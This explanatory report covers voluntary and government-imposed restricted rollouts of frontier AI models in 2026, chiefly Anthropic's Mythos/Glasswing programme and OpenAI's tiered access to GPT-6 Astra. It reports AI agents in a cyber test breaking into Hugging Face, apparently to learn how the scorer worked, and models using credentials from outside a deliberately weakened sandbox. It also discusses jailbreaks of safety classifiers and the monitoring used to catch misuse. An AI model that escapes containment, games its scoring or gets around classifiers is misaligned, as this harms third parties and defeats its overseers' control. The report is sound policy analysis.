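# Voluntary limits on releasing frontier AI models, and the developers that have not joined them

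## What a restricted rollout is and what a developer can promise

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) are American examples, and DeepSeek is a Chinese one. In the years after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, these companies usually opened a new model to any customer at launch or soon after, and some let anyone download it. In 2026 several of them began using restricted rollouts for their strongest models, which means they gave the model, or its most dangerous capabilities, only to selected users, sometimes for a few weeks and sometimes with no end date.

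In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Attackers could use such a model to find the same flaws that engineers want to repair, so it matters who gets it first. Defenders who have it a month early can patch the flaws it finds. But holding a model back costs the developer money, and a rival that doesn't hold back can take its customers and release the same capability anyway. The benefit of a restricted rollout therefore depends in large part on what each developer has promised, and to whom.

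### Who gets the model, and when

A staged release is a restricted rollout that widens in planned steps as evidence about risk comes in. OpenAI presented its June 2026 launch of GPT-5.6 Sol in roughly this way. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that only customers approved by the Trump administration could use the model at first. OpenAI expected broader availability within weeks.

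Under trusted access, vetted users get a model with fewer safeguards than the public version. Anthropic tried this in the same month. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a small number of trusted organisations Mythos 5, a version of Fable without the strict biological and cyber safeguards.

In pre-release testing, a government body or another outside party evaluates a model before the public can use it. In the United States, the government body is usually the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests models by agreement with developers. An open-weight release puts a model's trained parameters online for anyone to download.

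Suppose a developer finishes a model called Heron at the end of February. Heron writes good code and can also break into widely used software. The table shows access to Heron over its first three months under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted rollout with no end date | Forty organisations that the developer picked | The same forty | The forty, plus a few whose applications the developer accepted |
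| Staged release | The forty | Several thousand business customers, if March brought no serious misuse | Everyone, if April went well too |
| Trusted access | Everyone gets a Heron that refuses to write attack code; vetted security teams get one that will write it | The same, with more vetted teams | The same |
| Pre-release testing | The testers | Whoever the developer chooses, once it has the results | Whoever the developer chooses |
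| Open-weight release | Anyone | Anyone, including people who have stripped out the safeguards | Anyone, even if the developer now regrets it |

Unlike the other arrangements, pre-release testing doesn't by itself determine who gets access after the test ends. Its effect depends on whether the tester can block a release or only advise. Developers can also combine the arrangements, for example by giving access to testers in March and the forty in April, then releasing a filtered public version in May. They can't reverse an open-weight release, because they can't delete downloaded copies the way they can cut off a customer who uses Heron through their servers.

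None of the five rows covers the developer's own staff, who may be using Heron from the day training ends. Business Today reported in *'Stop training new models'* that researchers have warned of risks from internal testing and use. A restricted rollout is therefore at best a partial safeguard.

### Release promises before 2026

OpenAI used a staged release as early as 2019, for GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. When it announced the model in February, it withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published a much smaller version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Each step was an open-weight release, so OpenAI could halt the rollout at any point but could not withdraw a version it had already published. OpenAI was also acting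 alone, and a single developer can delay a model's availability only until others build an equivalent. In August 2019 a group at Brown University published its own replication of the full-size model, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the White House, and eight more joined that September. Their commitments on release were to have their own staff and outside experts test models beforehand, to report publicly what the models could and could not do, and to protect unreleased weights so that they came out only when the company intended. They did not promise to withhold a model from anyone, so a signatory could test a model, find that it helped with cyberattacks, report the finding and sell the model to the public the same day without breaking its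 commitments. The companies kept even these commitments unevenly.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, came closer to a rule about release. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards, and to set thresholds in it beyond which the company would consider a risk intolerable. In the extreme case, the signatory promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds, and the commitments did not require it to give a model to some users before others.

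The deadline for the Seoul promise was the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that sixteen companies signed at Seoul and four joined later, but only twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025. By those counts, at least eight of the twenty signatories were late.

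### Four kinds of promise

The most common kind is a company's own policy, which the company writes, interprets and can change. On 30 November 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He also moved the early training of the next model from November to January, and he will extend that delay if he is not satisfied with progress on security by then, according to UA.News in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic decides what counts as satisfactory. Some developers go further and write exceptions into the policy. Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has had an adjustment clause that lets the company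 relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them.

Agreements between developers and a government, which bring in a second party, also exist, at least in the United States. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for federal officials to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before public release. O'Brien noted that the order made participation voluntary and that officials had not finished the framework. Citing a Financial Times report, Stan (2026) wrote in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* that by early July the government was negotiating with companies over release standards that would also clarify who gets access inside the country and abroad.

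It can be hard to tell how voluntary such an agreement is. The Commerce Department effectively banned Mythos 5, and two weeks later the administration let Anthropic give it to a small group of defenders. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request, and said at the time that it did not want this process to become the long-term default.

Several companies can also sign the same pledge, as happened with the commitments of 2023 and 2024. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed another, the White House Accord of September 2026 on internal controls and audits. Each company makes its promise to the government or the public, not to the other signatories, so if Meta broke such a pledge, Google would have no claim against it.

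A binding agreement between rivals would give Google that claim. To cover restricted rollouts, it would have to specify the models, the permitted users and the length of the restriction. It would also have to let each company check on the others and penalize cheating. No such agreement is public. Competition law is probably the largest obstacle, since antitrust authorities exist to stop companies from jointly deciding to withhold a product from customers.

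In September, Amodei set out a plan for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with employee-like access, regardless of what anyone else did. Coordination among companies was a separate step, and Amodei wrote that some forms of it were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

### Whether rivals have made a pact

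No news report from November or early December 2026 describes a pact between laboratories on restricted rollouts, though several events reported then could be mistaken for one.

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed "common limits" that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens. Log-perplexity averages, over the *N* tokens of a test text, the model's surprise at each token that actually came next:

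$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's own perplexity figures, where lower is better: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model with which the company began to resolve open mathematics problems. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.7.

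This proposal is about training, so a company could respect the limit and still release everything below it to the whole world on the first day. Pachocki named no initial limit or starting date (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*), and The Vanguard USA found no sign that any other developer had agreed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. He suggested that a discussion of perplexity could further the goals of the White House Accord, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. That would make the idea at most an addition to an existing pledge.

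Rival developers would also have trouble measuring the same thing. Davidmanheim (2026) objected in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 80 units. If the first splits the passage into 100 tokens and the second into 120, they score 0.80 and 0.67. Under a limit that barred scores below 0.7, only the second model's developer would be in breach. Counting per character would fix this, but the companies would still have to agree on a test text, and Pachocki himself listed the differences between developers' datasets among the metric's weaknesses.

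On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei announced Anthropic's pause, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence. UA.News described two separate statements with different proposals, although the timing suggests coordination. Amodei called Anthropic's steps "voluntary and unilateral" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and argued that only a law could make compliance widespread.

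The closest thing to a joint arrangement is a statement that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI both published on 5 December, about weaknesses that their unreleased models had helped researchers find in widely used cryptography. Both companies said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to their models, but neither promised the other anything about who may use a model. The statement sets no duration, no way to check compliance and no penalty.

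Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that the newest models can be released safely at all. Mills (2026) reported this for Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drawing on more than two dozen sources. According to Business Today's account of that report, one option under consideration is to offer advanced systems only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. That would be a restricted rollout, but nothing in the account suggests that either company would make its choice depend on the other's.

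The companies could have made a private agreement that the press didn't report, but a secret pact would fit badly with what their leaders were doing in public. Earlier in the year, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed a statement that the tools to coordinate across the frontier did not yet exist, as The Decoder reported in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. In late November both men were still publishing proposals for how such coordination might work.

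### What "has not joined" can mean

There is no general pact, so saying that a developer "has not joined" is meaningless unless the writer names a scheme. Even then, the phrase can describe four different situations.

A developer that has not joined an agreement may have refused, or it may not have been invited. Only a refusal reveals much about its attitude, and establishing a refusal requires evidence that somebody made an offer. Amazon and Microsoft are both on METR's list of companies with published safety frameworks, and neither is among the six signatories of the White House Accord, but the list of signatories doesn't show whether the White House asked them.

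A developer may also be ineligible to join. The framework under the June 2026 executive order applies only to covered frontier models, which the government designates using partly classified tests, so a company with no designated models has nothing to submit. In the extreme case, the limit is one company's own policy, such as Anthropic's decision to pause releases, which no other developer can join. Sometimes the reason a developer has not joined is unknown because neither the developer nor the scheme's organiser has commented on it.

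The term "outside developer" covers all four situations and is not a judgement about how cautious a developer is. An outside developer may restrict its models more tightly than a member does. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, when there was no scheme for it to join.

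## Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos models

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 under its own policy and chose the first users. By November it was selling a public version and taking applications for the restricted one. Between those dates, a US government order took both versions offline for most of three weeks.

### Project Glasswing

According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, news of the model leaked when a misconfigured content management system exposed a blog post. In the post, Anthropic warned that models would soon exploit vulnerabilities far faster than defenders could respond. Anthropic officially announced the model on 7 April, along with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access so they could find and repair flaws in important software.

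Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's developers don't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem. In the Linux kernel, the model combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine. The maintainers had patched all the flaws in these examples before the announcement. For many others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash of the details, which would let it prove later what it had known without helping attackers in the meantime.

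Anthropic named eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them.

Partners could use the model for defensive work on their own systems and on open-source code. Anthropic expected this work to include searching for vulnerabilities, testing compiled programs without their source code, and penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Partners were to share their findings with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90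 days.

Anthropic committed to very little about release in these terms. It stated only an intention when it wrote that it did "not plan" to make Mythos Preview generally available. It wanted to offer models of the same class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs, but it set no test for those safeguards to pass.

The terms committed the partners to even less. Google, which also develops frontier models, joined Glasswing as a user of Anthropic's model, and the published terms do not limit how it releases its own. OpenAI, Meta and xAI are not among the named partners, but joining would have given them access to Anthropic's model without restricting how they release theirs.

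### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model sound powerful, so outside evidence matters. The best early evidence came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked AI cyber capabilities since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* rated the model a step up over earlier ones, at a time when these capabilities were already improving quickly.

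The most demanding test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the entire network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The model also solved 73 percent of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

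In May AISI reported that a later saved version, or checkpoint, of the same model completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Long attacks are sensitive to small improvements. Suppose that every step is equally hard, that the steps are independent, and that one failure ends the attempt. If the model succeeds at each step with probability *p*, it completes the whole attack with probability

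$$P = p^{32}$$

A completion rate of 30 percent then requires *p* of about 0.963, and 60 percent requires about 0.984. Real attacks are more complicated, since some steps are harder than others and a model can often retry. Still, a gain of around two percentage points per step would double the completion rate.

Ten attempts is also a small sample. If the two checkpoints were equally good, a gap as wide as 3 versus 6 would appear by chance more than a third of the time. The "Cooling Tower" result is therefore probably better evidence that the newer checkpoint had improved.

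The simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the results don't show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended bank. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported that the model could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks. The tests do support Anthropic's concern about weakly defended organisations, which are also the least likely to patch quickly.

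The May results also included OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, matching Mythos Preview's April score. Anthropic described GPT-5.5's ability to find vulnerabilities as widely available by June, so Glasswing gave defenders a short head start, at least on this test.

### One model under two names

On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The first 50 or so partners had by then found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The bottleneck had shifted from finding flaws to checking, disclosing and patching them. Anthropic also wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

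A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and called the safeguards robust enough for general release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Readers who relied on the 2 June post would have expected a longer wait, and the post may already have been out of date when it appeared.

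Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 share one underlying model but have different classifiers, which are separate AI systems that monitor conversations and stop the model from answering certain requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists three subjects that triggered the classifiers: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's outputs to train another).

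Suppose a programmer asks Fable 5 to speed up a slow database query. The classifiers do not flag the request, and Fable answers. If she then asks it to write code that exploits a flaw in a web server, a classifier flags the request. Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker Anthropic model, answers instead, and she gets a notice about the switch. A Glasswing partner who sends the same request to Mythos 5 gets an answer from Mythos 5.

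Anthropic set the classifiers to err on the side of blocking, so they also caught harmless requests. Anthropic reported that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. That figure covers all users, so it gives little indication of how often a security engineer or a biologist triggered them.

Anthropic lifted only some of Mythos 5's safeguards, and which ones depended on the user group. Glasswing partners got the model with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic planned a separate programme to give a small number of biology researchers the model with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but the cyber safeguards in place. It also began keeping all traffic on both models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

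The public release depended on how hard the classifiers were to get around. A jailbreak is a prompt or technique that gets a model past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Anthropic paid outside researchers to look for a universal jailbreak, and they had found none after more than 1,000 hours, but AISI made progress towards one during a brief initial test. Anthropic conceded that it probably could not rule out universal jailbreaks, and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch in time.

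### The export controls of June 2026

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

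The government's letter did not specify the national security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak. It complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a commercial product, and that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic wanted officials to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute, but argued that this order did not follow such a process.

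Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later said that researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business was a Glasswing launch partner, had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic did not explain how the report reached the government.

Anthropic repeated the work with other models, and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the one exploit, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the controls denied foreigners help they could already get elsewhere, including from China. But Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, and the government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't check whether officials had other grounds.

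The models came back in stages:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | The government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

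The public had no access to Fable 5 for 19 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the end of the controls (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Some Mythos users waited longer; on 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its remaining domestic and foreign partners.

The same underlying model returned with an additional classifier, which Anthropic trained to recognise the technique in the Amazon report. The classifier blocked that technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and considered both sets extraordinarily strong, which weakens the case that the new classifier fixed a serious flaw.

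Anthropic also committed to giving the government access, before broad release, to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It said it would quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued earlier work, including work on the executive order of 2 June. Anthropic did not say whether any of these commitments was a condition for lifting the controls.

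With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, the company also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria:

- how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily others can find it

The Amazon technique would score low on the first of these if weaker models can do the same work. Anthropic is not neutral on this question, because it proposed the scale after a dispute in which it had argued that they can. But the dispute might have been shorter if the two sides had already agreed on some scale.

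The episode also changed who chose the partners. In April, Anthropic announced its own list while holding discussions with officials. After June, it needed the government's cooperation to widen access to Mythos 5, and in August it still described Glasswing's expansion as joint work with the government.

### From chosen partners to applicants

Over the summer Anthropic looked for ways to spread the benefits of Mythos without giving more people direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a user who can type anything into a model can try to steer it towards an attack, whereas a scanning tool shows its user only a list of flaws and suggested patches. From 21 August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans could run Mythos 5 on their own code through such a tool, Claude Security.

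On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, through which security teams apply for one of three levels of access, and moved the Glasswing members to the Specialized Access level. Version 5.2 of both models followed on 9 November, with a similar programme for life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

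The public version has also become less restrictive. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with a larger drop for cybersecurity than for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Both claims can be true only if Fable 5.2 blocks far fewer harmless requests, which is plausible given how cautiously Anthropic set the first classifiers.

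By then, Mythos models were no longer clearly more skilled than Anthropic's other models. Anthropic measures how many of 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities a model can find again. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 78.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 89.6 percent for Mythos 5.2. Opus 5.5, from Anthropic's ordinary commercial line, scored 81.3 percent with its safeguards off, beating Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had restricted to vetted partners in September. This helps explain why the verification programme, which limits who can have safeguards removed, covers Opus and Sonnet models too.

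Vetting users does not reduce risks from the model itself. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from everything around it. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping the sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside it in 39 percent of the scenarios, compared with 21 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2. The partners who received Mythos 5 in June got the model most prone to this of the three, and even an honest, competent security team could have had trouble with it.

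### Whether the selection favours large firms

Anthropic chose its first partners privately, and many were very large. In Fortune, Nolan (2026) called them a group of "Big Tech and cybersecurity firms". The website Tech Jack Solutions asked who governs a coalition whose members also compete commercially.

CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both launch partners, sell security products, and early access to the best bug-finding model could help them improve those products before a smaller competitor can try it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were also launch partners, and participants could use Mythos Preview through those companies' cloud services, so the three largest cloud providers could earn money from the restricted model as well as use it themselves.

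Anthropic has not answered this objection directly in its announcements, but it has explained that it selected organisations because of the damage that a successful attack would cause. For most of the organisations that joined in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A flaw in Windows or Linux exposes millions of organisations that will never use Mythos, and they benefit when the vendor fixes it. Anthropic has also given smaller organisations some help. It donated $4 million to open-source security groups in April and let maintainers of open-source software apply for access. In August it added a fund with $35 million in credits for open-source security.

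That is a good defence of whom Anthropic admitted first, even though choosing by the number of people affected will mostly favour large companies. A regional hospital would not qualify, but it probably gains more from patches to the software it buys than from running Mythos itself.

The defence is weaker for security vendors, because the smaller ones lose business while they wait for access. They can apply through the verification programmes, but Anthropic still runs these. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and governments might eventually take over this kind of work. Such a body could also hear from a security firm that Anthropic had turned down in favour of a larger competitor.

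## OpenAI's tiered access to GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI, like Anthropic, now sells the public a filtered version of its strongest model and lets vetted security teams do more with it. This arrangement grew out of a written policy that has listed the capabilities requiring extra safeguards since December 2023. In 2026, OpenAI's models went from the policy's High level for cybersecurity to its Critical level in about seven months. The company had to work out what Critical meant in practice while it was training the model.

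### What High and Critical mean

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research itself). It aims to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes a bottleneck that limits how many attacks people can carry out. It might automate a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target, or automate the search for useful vulnerabilities and the writing of code that exploits them. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

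- With tools but no human help, it can find zero-day flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems and write working exploits for them.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish.

For a High model, OpenAI must have strong security controls. It must also have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model, and safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its developer's intentions) before its own staff use the model on a large scale. A Critical model requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. But in 2025 the company had not worked out what those safeguards should be, so the framework required it to halt further development until it had.

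Neither level determines who may use the model. The framework lists three arguments OpenAI can make that malicious users won't cause severe harm: the model reliably refuses, monitoring catches them in time, or the people with access can be trusted. Restricting access supports only the last. OpenAI could therefore release a Critical model to everyone if it were confident enough in the model's refusals and its monitoring, as it roughly did with most of Astra's abilities.

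OpenAI also makes the decision itself. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends whether to treat the safeguards as good enough, leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. In 2025, the ailabwatch newsletter's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the policy mostly didn't say how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, and so wasn't much of a commitment. It also noted that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

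### From GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.6

OpenAI had already said in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release). Security professionals who need more help than the ordinary version gives can seek it through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

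GPT-5.6 Sol was also rated High under OpenAI's framework. OpenAI previewed it to government-approved customers in late June and released it to the public on 9 July. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the government had worked closely with OpenAI before the July launch. OpenAI's framework does not call for a government-approved customer list at the High level, so the first limit on who could use GPT-5.6 came from the government. The later limits on Astra came from OpenAI's own policy.

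OpenAI also improved the filters for GPT-5.6 by adding activation classifiers, which check the model's internal activity as well as its text for signs of misuse. It extended the filters to cover more of the universal jailbreaks that its automated attackers had found.

### The Hugging Face incident and the Critical rating

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated in August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scorer worked. California has since sued OpenAI, and the company has agreed to let four outside assessors into its labs, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

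Astra was not involved, but its test results arrived a few weeks later. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. It paused internal work with Astra wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and let the rest continue.

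OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described a broader slowdown. For two weeks the company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI now required stronger isolation from the internet and automatic monitoring of what models did with tools. When the monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes roughly 20 percent of the computing power used by the work it covers. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August.

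These measures cover internal use, which a restricted rollout does not. OpenAI also loses research time to them, which makes them more credible than a promise about a future model.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra the company's first Critical model. Part of the evidence was Astra's score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test built on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model gets full marks for a flaw if any of five attempts ends with the model running code of its choosing, and partial marks for reaching earlier milestones.

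Astra may have earned some of that score by remembering published flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, recalled a different published one, and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 V8 flaws disclosed between June and August, after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days during the test.

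The experts' tests on real software are probably better evidence. Astra built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox when the browser opened an HTML file, then ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to get from an ordinary account to full control. These examples cover one browser and one operating system, whereas the definition of Critical refers to many critical systems. The rating was a judgement call, and OpenAI seems to have been cautious.

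It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its own rule about Critical models. Taken literally, the rule required OpenAI to stop developing Astra until it had specified a Critical standard, and the company stopped only parts of that work. OpenAI could reply that on 7 August it only suspected Astra was Critical, and that it had safeguards ready by the time it was sure. But the framework also said that OpenAI expected to update the policy before any model reached that level, and on 18 August the company was still planning the update. Two weeks later, in a single post, it confirmed the rating, described the safeguards and declared them sufficient. Outsiders had no standard written beforehand to check that judgment against.

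### Who can do what with Astra

OpenAI staggered Astra's release by customer group and also limited what most customers could do with it. Organisations in its Daybreak Access programme got access first, on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The wait annoyed customers, and TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported that Altman apologised and promised broader access soon.

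The limits on cybersecurity work had no end date. At launch the public version would help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security problems, but it would not create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI's plan gave different users different amounts of help:

| User | Cybersecurity help from Astra |
|---|---|
| Paying ChatGPT users and developers | Defensive tasks such as secure code review, but no exploits |
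| Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk | Less than other customers get, because Astra refuses more borderline requests |
| A small group of alpha testers | Advanced security work from the start |
| Members of Daybreak Blue | Advanced defensive work, once OpenAI extends access beyond the testers |

Astra's hacking scores in *Path to Astra* come from the Daybreak Blue configuration, so they overstate what an ordinary customer could get from the model without a jailbreak.

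Organisations apply to join Daybreak, and OpenAI decides whom to admit. *Path to Astra* gives no criteria for choosing the testers and no date or test result that would open Daybreak Blue to more users. It says that OpenAI expects the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, and that it will keep adjusting them. Daybreak resembles the early months of Glasswing in that the developer has said it intends to ease access but decides how quickly to do so.

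Tech Jack Solutions, in a second-hand account of a report by eWeek, wrote that Daybreak users and users of an earlier security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, would have to enrol in stricter account protection from 1 June, and warned that this could mean buying hardware security keys. The requirement makes sense for accounts with access to dangerous capabilities, because checking who applies is of little use if an attacker can steal an approved user's password.

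The safeguards also affect people who have no interest in hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse or for unauthorised action by the model. A ChatGPT user may then have to review the flagged action before Astra continues. If a developer is using Astra through OpenAI's API, the task stops, so an agent left running overnight could quit hours before anyone notices.

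### How much the safeguards can bear

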